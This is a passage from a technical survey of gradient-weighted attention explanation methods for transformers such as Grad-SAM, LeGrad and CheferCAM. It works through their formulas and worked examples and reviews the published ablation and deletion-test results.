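A token that already has nearly all the attention is another difficult case. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.99 and a gradient of 4, and the rest of the row has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 0. The weighted average gradient is 3.96, so the token's score gradient is 0.99 × 0.04, or about 0.04. That slope is correct because the token has almost no attention left to gain, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the head could not attend to the token at all. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution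 patching, found that gradients approximate such saturated attention poorly and can miss important components. It proposes recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, apply the same idea to blocking a token. They work with models that describe pictures in words. Blocking means that the head can't attend to the token, and the softmax shares out its weight among the rest. To first order, the target output then falls by

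A_ij (∇A_ij − Σ_k A_ik ∇A_ik) / (1 − A_ij)

For the saturated token this gives 0.0396 / 0.01 = 3.96, the whole contribution. Here are all the measures for the earlier example:

| Quantity | "not" | "great" | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attention gradient | 4 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Product after the value offset | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Gradient with respect to the score | 0.384 | −0.348 | −0.036 |
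| Estimated fall if the head can't attend to the token | 0.43 | −0.50 | −0.09 |

[SEP] has a negative score in the last two rows, although its message slightly supports "negative". Blocking [SEP] would shift its attention to "not" and "great", which together support "negative" more strongly than [SEP] does. In the last row, "great" is also the most influential token, because blocking it frees three times as much attention as blocking "not".

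Wahba and colleagues checked the formula by blocking parts of the image, one head at a time, for about 1,000 words in each of six models. Within a word, the estimated and measured effects ranked the heads almost identically, with a median correlation of at least 0.999. This test was fairly easy because they measured the effect at the head's own layer, by applying the model's final step to that layer's vector. That left out the later layers, where most of the error usually arises. In a separate test, they measured the final output. Blocking the chosen heads' view of the whole image lowered the log-probability of the word by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of photographs, while blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. The ranking picks out influential heads, but these tests don't show that the estimated sizes of the effects are accurate for the final output.

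### Choosing the target output

All of these quantities depend on the choice of y, which varies between papers. Grad-SAM uses the logit of the correct class. Hao and colleagues use the probability of the correct class when they rank heads, while Michel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the loss. Another option is the difference between two logits.

Probabilities come from a softmax over the logits, so their gradients have the same form as the score gradient. If z_k is the logit of class k, p_k its probability and a any number inside the network, then

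∂p_c/∂a = p_c (∂z_c/∂a − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂a)

The gradient of log p_c is the part in brackets. The usual training loss is −log p_c for the correct class, so its gradient is the same with the sign reversed. If scores are computed from the loss without taking absolute values, a positive score therefore means the token made the prediction worse.

When the model is confident, the bracket shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits as p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999, these are −0.001 and, for all the other classes together, 0.001. Every gradient further back in the network starts from these tiny numbers. With two classes, suppose the difference between the logits has a gradient of 4 with respect to some attention weight:

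| Target output | Gradient if p = 0.5 | Gradient if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits | 4 | 4 |
| Probability | 1 | 0.004 |
| Log-probability | 2 | 0.004 |
| Loss | −2 | −0.004 |

For a single input, the shrinkage affects all attention weights equally, so the ranking of the tokens doesn't change. But it matters when researchers average over many inputs, because the inputs on which the model is unsure or wrong will dominate the average. It also matters for methods that add the products to a fixed number representing the residual connection.

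The small gradients can also give poor estimates of the effect of deleting a message. Suppose a message adds 4 to the difference between the logits, and the model is 99.9 per cent sure. Without the message, the difference would fall from about 6.9 to 2.9 and the probability to about 0.948. The loss would rise by 0.052, 13 times the first-order estimate of 0.004. A first-order estimate of the change in the logit difference would be exact here, because the whole error comes from the final softmax.

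The logit of a single class doesn't shrink in this way, but it can change without affecting the probabilities. This happens when the same number, which may depend on the input, is added to every logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier so that all its logits depended strongly on one corner of the picture, while its probabilities stayed the same. The change badly distorted heatmaps based on the logits but had no effect on those based on the probabilities. The tampering was deliberate, but a milder version of the problem could arise in any classifier. If more attention to "film" raises the logits for "negative" and "positive" equally, a logit-based explanation will show "film" as supporting whichever class we ask about.

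Experiments haven't settled the choice between logits and probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a probability-based heatmap from Grad-CAM is a combination of the logit-based heatmaps for all the classes, and warns that a logit-based heatmap may also highlight evidence for other classes. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant part of the image better when they explained logits. Choosing between probability and log-probability matters much less. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) rarely found a noticeable difference between them. This is consistent with the formula, in which the two gradients for any one input differ only by the factor p_c.

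The difference between two logits avoids both the shrinkage and the offset, but it requires choosing an alternative output to compare against. In a language model, the evidence for "dog" over "cat" may be quite different from the evidence for "dog" over "the".

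## Combining attention heads and handling negative scores

Multiplying each of BERT-base's 144 attention maps by its gradient gives 144 maps of products. An explanation needs one score per token, so a method has to merge these maps, and most do so by adding or averaging. Many of the products are negative, and how a method treats them can change which token scores highest.

### Adding, clipping and cancelling

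In one head, column j of the product map covers every message that comes from token j. Since ∇A_ij = g_i · v_j, the column adds up to

Σ_i A_ij ∇A_ij = (Σ_i A_ij g_i) · v_j = (∂y/∂v_j) · v_j

This is gradient times input, with token j's value vector as the input. If we add up the scores from all the heads in a layer and keep their signs, we get a first-order estimate of how much the target output would fall if we removed token j's messages at that layer.

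Many methods instead replace negative numbers with zero. This is called *clipping*, and papers usually write it as ReLU, the name of the function that does it. Attention weights are never negative, so clipping the gradient and clipping the product give the same result:

A_ij · max(0, ∇A_ij) = max(0, A_ij ∇A_ij)

It does matter whether we clip before or after adding up the heads. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "a slow but charming film", the target output is the logit for "negative", and there are two heads. One head connects "but" with the complaint and the other connects it with the praise:

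| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Signed sum | Clip, then add | Add, then clip | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "but" | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| "charming" | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The signed sum ranks "slow" first, while clipping before adding ranks "but" first, even though removing both of its messages would, to first order, barely change the output. The effect can be much larger with more heads. For example, a token with products of 0.01 in 72 heads and −0.01 in the other 72 has a signed sum of zero but a clipped sum of 0.72.

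Published methods differ on whether to clip negative scores before or after adding up the heads. Grad-SAM clips first. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) use a baseline version of gradient-weighted attention that adds up the heads first. Neither order avoids the value-offset problem, which can change a product's sign before any clipping or adding.

The signed sum has done worse than the clipped sum in most experiments so far, which is surprising because only the signed sum has a clear meaning.

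### Grad-SAM and its ablation

*Grad-SAM* scores token j by averaging clipped products over all L layers, H heads and N tokens:

score_j = (1/LHN) Σ_layers Σ_heads Σ_i A_ij · max(0, ∇A_ij)

(The original formula sums over a row because A_ij there denotes the attention that i receives from j. That row is a column in the notation used here.) The method never selects [CLS], [SEP] or padding tokens.

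The practical reason given for clipping is that negative products of attention weights and gradients can together outweigh the few positive ones that carry the useful information. In BERT, only a few attention weights are large, and a great many are close to zero and have negative gradients.

The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, used BERT-base models trained on several classification tasks. One test masked all but the top-ranked 30 per cent of tokens in IMDB film reviews and 20 per cent in AG News articles, then measured the F1 score. Another masked the top 20 per cent and measured AOPC, which here means the drop in accuracy. SST is a set of short film-review sentences. Higher is better in every column.

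| Score used to rank tokens | F1, IMDB | F1, AG News | AOPC, IMDB | AOPC, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | .837 | .855 | .047 | .113 |
| Attention gradients | .715 | .792 | .031 | .072 |
| Product, unclipped | .743 | .778 | .052 | .152 |
| Clipped gradients, no weights | .946 | .911 | .059 | .179 |
| Grad-SAM (clipped product) | .949 | .921 | .065 | .195 |

The IMDB model scored .957 with the full text and nearly as well with only the 30 per cent of tokens that Grad-SAM picked. Clipping accounted for most of the improvement. It raised the IMDB score by .231 for the gradients and by .206 for their product with the attention weights, while multiplying the clipped gradients by the weights added only .003. The weights helped somewhat more when the top tokens were masked, raising AOPC on SST from .179 to .195. On AG News, Grad-SAM did worse than a ranking by the classification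 token's attention, with an AOPC of .14 compared with .177.

The unclipped product did worse than attention alone on IMDB, which is a bit puzzling. Part of the reason may be that *Grad-SAM* explains a single logit for two-class tasks. If that logit stands for "positive", a signed ranking of a negative review puts the words of praise at the top, and a model given only those words will tend to get the label wrong. Clipped scores may suffer less, because a token with large messages in both directions, like "but" in the example, still scores highly. The choice of logit can't be the whole explanation, though, because on AG News the target was the logit of the correct topic and the unclipped product still trailed Grad-SAM by .143.

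### Leaving out the attention weights

If the attention weights add so little to clipped gradients, one could drop them. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, do this for vision transformers, in a method that later appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. At each layer, average the token vectors and apply the model's final classification step to the result, as if the network ended there. This gives a score for the chosen class at that layer.
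2. Compute the gradient of this score with respect to the same layer's attention maps, and clip it.
3. Average over the heads and over all the tokens that do the attending, which leaves one number per image patch.
4. Average over the layers, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

For models that match images with text, the target is the similarity between the image and a description such as "a photo of a cat".

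Bousselham and colleagues compared LeGrad with CheferCAM, a method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf that clips gradient-weighted attention and multiplies the resulting maps through the layers. They measured how well each map's bright area matched the outline of the object, using intersection over union (the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover). On ImageNet photographs, LeGrad scored 58.7 per cent and CheferCAM 47.5. On OpenImagesV7, which has thousands of object types and marks them with points instead of outlines, LeGrad scored 48.4 and CheferCAM 5.9.

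The second gap probably overstates LeGrad's advantage. The test counts a patch as bright if its rescaled value is above 0.5, so one very bright background patch can push the whole object below the threshold, even when the object's patches rank second, third and fourth. Maps built from attention weights are prone to this because vision transformers often attend strongly to a few background patches. A deletion test uses only the ranking, and the gap was much smaller on that test. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the area under the curve was 13.97 for LeGrad and 17.70 for CheferCAM (lower is better). With the least relevant removed first, it was 52.27 for LeGrad and 49.28 for CheferCAM (higher is better).

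The comparison also changes several things at once, because LeGrad omits the attention weights, uses a separate score at each layer, and adds layers instead of multiplying them. An ablation on a larger model, ViT-L/14, separates some of these changes. With the least relevant pixels removed first, the full method scored 54.48, compared with 52.01 without clipping and 49.32 with only the final layer's score. Dropping the intermediate layers' scores therefore lowered the result about twice as much as dropping the clipping. On the still larger ViT-H/14, clipping raised the result on this test from 60.28 to 61.72 but made no difference when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

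The supplement to the conference version, *LeGrad* (2025), also tests partial clipping, which multiplies negative gradients by a number between 0 and 1:

| Negative gradients multiplied by | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full clipping) | 15.23 | 54.48 |
| 0.1 | 15.39 | 54.33 |
| 0.5 | 15.84 | 53.25 |
| 0.7 | 16.33 | 52.96 |
| 1 (no clipping) | 16.80 | 52.01 |

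The decline is steady, so the advantage of clipping is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. The decline is also much smaller than the drop in the Grad-SAM ablation.

*LeGrad* justifies clipping by noting that the background patches with large attention weights, known as "register" tokens, have gradients close to zero. This is a good reason to use gradients, but it doesn't support clipping, because a gradient close to zero contributes almost nothing whether or not it is clipped.

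Bousselham and colleagues adapted the method to models that generate text about pictures, and tested clipping again on four of them. Clipping raised the overlap with object outlines from 31.56 to 36.34 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and from 30.44 to 32.48 per cent in Florence-2, but by less than one percentage point in BakLLaVA and PaliGemma.

### Absolute values and signed maps

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation and keeps every product, but the map no longer depends much on the chosen class. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The attention gradients for the two classes are therefore exact opposites, and their absolute values are identical.

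Cui and colleagues found much the same with a thousand classes. They corrected ViT-base's attention maps with clipped, absolute and signed gradients, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The absolute version highlighted objects and not the background, but it didn't distinguish objects of different classes. They interpret it as showing what the encoder attends to, without the classifier's influence.

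The signed version worked well on pictures with two objects. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, with "zebra" as the target, it gave the zebra positive scores and the elephant negative ones, whereas the clipped version often gave the elephant some positive scores too. On pictures with a single object, the signed version did poorly, covering only part of the object. Cui and colleagues attribute this to competition between classes. When the picture shows only a snail, all thousand class scores depend on the same region, so evidence for and against "snail" lies in the same patches.

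To remedy this, they introduce a competing class, either by pasting a second object beside the first or by using the difference between two logits. In one case, a photograph of a bald eagle was labelled "kite", and a signed map comparing the two classes marked the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite", which makes no sense for the bird. They then looked through the training images and found many bald eagles labelled "kite", so the signed map had led to a discovery that someone could check independently.

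The numerical evidence is weaker. Cui and colleagues pasted a zebra beside each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran a deletion test. The signed and clipped versions did about equally well when the most relevant tokens were deleted first, and the signed version did clearly better when the least relevant were deleted first. The signed version gives the zebra negative scores, so deleting the least relevant tokens first removes the zebra at the start and raises the model's accuracy on the original object. A method can therefore score well on this test by finding a competitor that the experimenters added. This is a real ability, but most ImageNet photographs don't require it.

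### Keeping the evidence against a class

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, built a method called BiCAM around signed scores. In each head, it multiplies the value vectors by the gradient of the class logit with respect to the classification token's head output, then weights the result by attention. Because ∇A_ij = g_i · v_j, this is gradient-weighted attention for the classification token's row. BiCAM sums the results over the heads and the last eight of ViT-base's twelve layers, without clipping at any step. Its only change to the attention weights is to halve the scores that go into the softmax, which spreads the attention more evenly.

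In the resulting maps, red patches support the class and blue patches count against it. When Su and Luo asked about "tusker" in a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant was red and the zebra blue, and asking about "zebra" reversed the colours. They warn that blue means the score would fall if the model's internal signal from that patch grew slightly, which isn't strictly the same as the score rising if the patch were absent.

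They measured faithfulness as the area under the deletion curve with the least important patches removed first, minus the area with the most important removed first. The strongest rival was AGCAM, which also combines attention with gradients but keeps only positive evidence:

| Images | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes per picture | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes per picture | 0.414 | 0.441 |

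The advantage is larger on pictures with two classes, as one would expect if the negative scores mark competing objects. On ImageNet, it comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first, and AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first. The blue areas also overlapped loosely with the other objects in the picture, with an intersection over union of 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO. The corresponding figures for the red areas and the chosen object were 0.37 and 0.30.

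These results don't isolate the effect of the signs, because BiCAM and AGCAM differ in other ways and Su and Luo don't report a clipped version of BiCAM. The other settings clearly affect the results. On VOC, the published settings gave an overlap of 0.37 with the chosen object and a faithfulness of 0.463. Using all twelve layers lowered the overlap to 0.28 but raised faithfulness to 0.475. Spreading the attention further raised faithfulness to 0.490 and cut the overlap to 0.21. The published settings therefore match the object's outline most closely, but explanations made with other settings predict the model's behaviour better. With the model's own attention weights, faithfulness was 0.447, still above AGCAM's.

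Signed maps also allow a new measurement, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of the negative ones (without their minus signs). Su and Luo found that this ratio rises when someone alters a picture slightly to fool the classifier. The rise separated altered pictures from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But measuring the rise requires the clean version of the same picture, which a defender normally wouldn't have. Su and Luo also didn't test the check against attackers who know about it.

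### Choosing which heads to count

A plain average gives every head the same say. Heads differ a great deal, however. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 encoder heads of models that translate from English, and used relevance propagation to estimate how much each head contributed to the output. A few heads in each layer dominated, and many of these had recognisable jobs:

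- *Positional* heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90 per cent of the time.
- *Syntactic* heads picked out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, clearly more often than one could by always guessing the most common distance.
- One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

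Voita and colleagues then trained the English–Russian model further with a penalty on the number of active heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15. On the subtitle data, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The training removed the specialised heads last. However, the encoder kept learning during the removal, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions from the others. The experiment therefore shows that a model can translate nearly as well with ten heads, but not that the original model used only ten.

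Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, turned this into an explanation method. They keep a head only if it is positional (the same relative position at least 80 per cent of the time) or syntactic, with four relations in the list: subjects, direct objects, adjectives and adverbs. They pass relevance back through these heads alone, multiply it by the attention gradients, clip, and combine the layers. As a control, they also tried random selections with the same number of heads. The table gives AOPC for BERT-base, where higher is better:

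| Dataset | All heads | Random heads | Syntactic and positional heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | .423 | .432 | .438 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | .384 | .387 | .392 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | .404 | .426 | .434 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | .144 | .142 | .148 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | .447 | .448 | .451 |

The chosen heads did best on all five datasets. But on SST-2 and Yelp, random heads gave well over half of the improvement, and on SST-2 the remaining difference of .006 is close to the standard deviation between random selections (.005). Song and colleagues conclude that irrelevant heads confuse the explanation. A simpler reading is that using fewer heads helps and that the heads' grammatical roles add a little. This fits their finding that syntactic heads alone scored .438 on SST-2 and positional heads alone .437.

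Gradients can also be used to choose the heads separately for each input. Multiplying attention by gradients already does this to some extent, since a head whose output hardly affects the target has small gradients and therefore small products. AttentionCAM also gives each head in the last layer a single weight, the average of its attention gradients, and then adds up the weighted attention maps. It performed badly in the deletion tests of Bousselham and colleagues on ViT-B/16, which removed the most relevant pixels first. It scored 34.12, while the same layer's attention maps without gradients scored 20.23 (lower is better). Averaging gradients over a whole map mixes the few entries that matter with thousands of irrelevant ones.

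The DEX-AR method weights each head by its largest gradient instead of the average, subtracting the largest gradient on any text token from the largest on any image token and setting negative results to zero. A head with maxima of 3 on the image and 1 on the text gets a weight of 2, while a head with 1 on the image and 3 on the text gets a weight of 0. In LLaVA-1.5, this raised the ratio of the map's brightness inside the object to that outside it, on a logarithmic scale, from 1.64 to 3.64. When Bousselham and colleagues used average gradients instead, the ratio fell to 1.09, worse than with no head selection.

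## Carrying relevance through layers by matrix multiplication

Merging the heads still leaves one map per layer, or 12 maps each in BERT-base and ViT-base. Grad-SAM and LeGrad average over the layers. This credits the token that was attended to, even if most of its vector came from other tokens in earlier layers. Rollout accounts for this mixing but gives the same map for every target output. Chefer and colleagues weight each layer's map by the attention gradient and then multiply the maps as rollout does. They published two versions, now usually called Transformer Attribution and CheferCAM.

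### Transformer Attribution

The earlier version, Transformer Attribution, starts from relevance propagation instead of attention weights. As the class score passes back through the network, the inputs to each operation share the relevance in proportion to what they contributed. If 4 and 2 add up to 6, and the 6 has a relevance of 3, then the 4 gets 2 and the 2 gets 1. In general, an input x_j to an operation with outputs L_i gets

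R_j = Σ_i x_j (∂L_i/∂x_j) · R_i / L_i

Two parts of a transformer cause trouble for this rule. One is the residual connection, where the old vector and the attention output can nearly cancel. If an entry of the old vector is 101 and attention adds −100, the result is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. The total is still right, but the parts are huge. The other is the multiplication of attention weights by values. Each product depends entirely on both of its factors, so the rule gives the full relevance to the weights and the full relevance to the values, which doubles the total. (Gradient times input has the same problem with x₁x₂.)

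Chefer and colleagues fix both problems by rescaling, so that each of the two inputs gets a share of the incoming relevance proportional to the absolute value of its total. In the example, the shares become 101/201 and 100/201, or about half each. The weights and the values also get half each. In layers with trained parameters, the method counts only positive contributions.

Every attention weight now has a relevance score. Writing R_A for the matrix of these scores in one head, the method computes for each layer

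Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

where ⁺ stands for clipping. It then adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the layers, with the last layer on the left:

C = (I + Ā⁽ᴸ⁾) · … · (I + Ā⁽²⁾) · (I + Ā⁽¹⁾)

The explanation is the classification token's row of C. For ViT, the 196 patch scores in this row form a 14 by 14 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image.

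Relevance propagation starts from the score of the chosen class but gives nearly the same map for every class, so the method multiplies the relevance by the gradient to distinguish the classes. The two quantities overlap, however. Without the rescaling and the restriction to positive contributions, the relevance rule reduces to gradient times input, divided by the class score. R_A would then be A ⊙ ∇A divided by that score, and multiplying it by ∇A would include the gradient twice.

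### CheferCAM

In their later paper, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each token contains only its own information. The method then applies the update once per layer, from the first to the last. R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, so this produces the same chain of matrices as before, with a different Ā. Other papers call the method GAE or GenAtt.

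CheferCAM needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which makes it much easier to implement than relevance propagation, which needs special code for every kind of layer in the network. For a model that writes text about a picture, Bousselham and colleagues apply the update separately for each generated word. They use that word's logit as the target output and read the last token's row instead of the classification token's.

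The update leaves out the feed-forward layers. This doesn't miss any routes between tokens, but a feed-forward layer can strengthen, weaken or erase what a token has taken in from others, and R doesn't change when it does. The attention gradients partly make up for this because they are computed back through the later feed-forward layers. Transformer Attribution passes relevance through the feed-forward layers to reach the attention weights, but its final matrix product also leaves them out.

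### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and its input has three tokens: [CLS], a and b. The table gives the weights and clipped products in that order.

| Attending token | Attention weights | Clipped products |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, a | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Layer 1, b | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 0.06 |

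The other rows of layer 2 don't affect the classification. In that layer, [CLS] gives b three times as much attention as it gives a. But the gradient is 3 for a and only 0.1 for b, so the message from a affects the output far more.

After layer 1, the rows of R are (1, 0, 0) for [CLS], (0, 1.1, 0.5) for a and (0, 0, 1) for b. Layer 2 then gives [CLS] the row

(1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1.1, 0.5) + 0.06 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0.66, 0.36)

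So a scores 0.66 and b scores 0.36. Most of b's score, 0.30, comes through a, which took in information from b in layer 1.

Rollout uses the raw weights and adds the identity to each map. (Leaving out the usual halving multiplies every score by four, which doesn't affect the order.) Its row for [CLS] is

1.2 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (0, 0.5, 1.5) = (2.4, 0.6, 1.0)

Rollout gives a 0.6 and b 1.0, which is the opposite order.

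The example also shows a weakness of multiplying gradient-weighted maps. In layer 1, the product for the message from b to a is 0.5. This already estimates how far the output would fall without that message, because the gradient covers everything after it, including layer 2. CheferCAM then multiplies the 0.5 by the 0.6 from layer 2, so the effect of layer 2 is counted twice.

As a result, the ranking can depend on the units of the target output. If we multiply the target output by 3, every gradient triples, but the model's decision stays the same. The score of a becomes 1.8 × 1.3 = 2.34, and the score of b becomes 1.8 × 1.5 + 0.18 = 2.88, so b now comes first. Grad-SAM doesn't have this problem because it only adds products, so tripling the gradients triples every score.

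Multiplying out the chain for two layers shows what happens when the gradients are small:

(I + Ā⁽²⁾)(I + Ā⁽¹⁾) = I + Ā⁽¹⁾ + Ā⁽²⁾ + Ā⁽²⁾Ā⁽¹⁾

If the products are around 0.01, the last term is around 0.0001, and CheferCAM does little more than add up the layers' maps. Products this small are likely when the target output is the probability of a very confident prediction. Chefer and colleagues themselves note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the accumulated values small.

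In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) compared multiplying layers with adding them on three vision transformers. They describe Grad-SAM as CheferCAM with the layers added instead of multiplied, though Grad-SAM also counts messages to every token, not just those that reach [CLS]. They found that multiplying many small numbers can make the scores vanish. In one model, a rollout-style method that clips its layer maps gave nearly blank heatmaps and did worse than a random ranking. CheferCAM's scores didn't vanish in any of the three models, but it still did worse than Grad-CAM on the largest, EVA Large. Mehri and colleagues recommend adding the layers, as AttCAT (a method built on token vectors) does, and often leaving out the first half because its scores are noisy.

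### How much of the improvement comes from the gradient

Chefer and colleagues tested both methods on ViT-base with the deletion tests described earlier. They also used intersection over union to compare the Transformer Attribution maps with hand-drawn object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
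|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| The same, with attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| The same, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| CheferCAM | 17.32 | 54.61 | – |

Transformer Attribution's overlap score is 6.53 points higher than rollout's. Without the attention gradient, the score falls by 2.07 points, about a third of the improvement. In the test that removes the most relevant pixels first, the gradient accounts for about 40 per cent of the improvement (1.20 of 3.02 points). In the test that removes the least relevant pixels first, it accounts for all of the improvement, because the version without gradients does slightly worse than rollout.

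These shares understate what the gradient can do without relevance scores. CheferCAM has no relevance scores, and it still gets 2.73 of the 3.02 points, or 90 per cent. The relevance scores without the gradient get 60 per cent. The two add up to far more than 100 per cent because they supply much of the same information, so either can partly replace the other. (The step from rollout to CheferCAM also includes clipping, so the 90 per cent isn't due to the gradient alone.)

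The multiplication through the layers matters about as much as the gradient does. Using only the last layer worsens the first-column score by 0.98 points and the overlap by 2.02. The last layer is still a good choice if only one can be used. A single layer near the input did much worse than rollout, scoring 27.33 with the most relevant pixels first and only 39.06 in overlap.

Both methods did better when they explained the correct class instead of the class the model predicted. Removing the most relevant pixels first, the test gave a lower area under the accuracy curve, 16.04 for Transformer Attribution and 16.72 for CheferCAM. This makes sense because the test counts correct answers, so removing the evidence for the correct class does the most damage. The improvement also confirms that the maps depend on which class is explained.

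A later test on medical images suggests that the whole benefit comes from this response. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches, most relevant first, by preventing the model from attending to them, and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. A random order scored 0.512, ordinary rollout 0.413, and a rollout with gradients 0.336. When they averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes, the score rose to 0.409, about the same as ordinary rollout. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of clipped ones, so the rise may not be due to averaging alone. The classifier's accuracy was only 57 per cent on 116 test scans.

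### Attention between text and images

Rollout and Transformer Attribution assume *self-attention*, where tokens attend to tokens in the same sequence. Some models also have *cross-attention* (or co-attention), where the tokens of one sequence attend to those of another. In LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, the words attend to regions of the image and the regions attend to the words. The attention map from 10 words to 36 regions has 10 rows and 36 columns, so we can't add an identity matrix to it or multiply it by itself.

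CheferCAM keeps four relevance matrices. R^tt holds the relevance of text tokens to text tokens, and R^ii holds the relevance of image tokens to image tokens. Both start as identity matrices. R^ti holds the relevance of image tokens to text tokens, and R^it holds the reverse. Both start at zero because neither sequence contains information from the other yet.

When the text tokens attend to each other, they mix both the words and the image information that they have already taken in, so the method updates two matrices:

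R^tt ← R^tt + Ā R^tt

R^ti ← R^ti + Ā R^ti

When the text tokens attend to the image, the updates are

R^ti ← R^ti + (R̄^tt)ᵀ Ā R̄^ii

R^tt ← R^tt + Ā R^it

The factor R̄^ii is included because each image token already contains information from other parts of the image. The last update accounts for information from the text that the image tokens may already contain, and which now returns to the text. For attention from the image to the text, the two sequences swap roles.

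The bar on R̄ denotes normalisation. R starts with ones on its diagonal, and gradients make its other entries small. The method therefore subtracts the identity, rescales each row of the remainder to sum to one, and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own information and the information it has taken in from its sequence.

The transposed factor, (R̄^tt)ᵀ, is harder to justify. It credits a word with an image region when some other token that contains the word attends to that region. One would expect a word to get credit instead for regions that reached it through other tokens. Chefer and colleagues tested removing the factors on both sides together, but not this one alone.

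An encoder-decoder model has one part that processes the input and another, the decoder, that produces the output while attending to the processed input. The encoder (e) never attends to the decoder (d), so the method needs only three matrices: R^ee, R^dd and R^de. It updates the first two with the self-attention rule. R^de changes both when the decoder tokens attend to each other and when they attend to the input:

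R^de ← R^de + Ā R^de

R^de ← R^de + (R̄^dd)ᵀ Ā R̄^ee

DETR, which detects objects in images, has one decoder token for each possible object. The row of R^de for that token shows which parts of the image led to the detection. Models such as VisualBERT, which join the text and image tokens into one sequence, need only the original self-attention update.

Chefer and colleagues ran deletion tests on LXMERT with 10,000 questions, removing either image regions or words. They reported the results as areas under the accuracy curve. For models with cross-attention, they had to adapt the older methods, mostly by using only the last cross-attention map.

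| Method | Image, most relevant first | Image, least relevant first | Text, most relevant first | Text, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Transformer Attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| CheferCAM | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| CheferCAM, replacing R with ĀR | 60.40 | 60.41 | 41.72 | 41.72 |

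CheferCAM did best in every column, but on text it hardly differs from Transformer Attribution. Adding relevance scores to CheferCAM didn't help in any column, so Chefer and colleagues recommend leaving them out. The differences on images are small partly because the model can often answer correctly from the question alone, so its accuracy stays well above zero even after the whole image is removed.

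The last row of the table comes from the supplement to the same paper. In this version, each layer's result replaces the earlier relevance instead of adding to it. Removing the most relevant words first then gives exactly the same area as removing the least relevant first, so the ranking contains no useful information. We would expect this if the scores had shrunk to almost nothing after so many multiplications, a problem that the identity matrix prevents.

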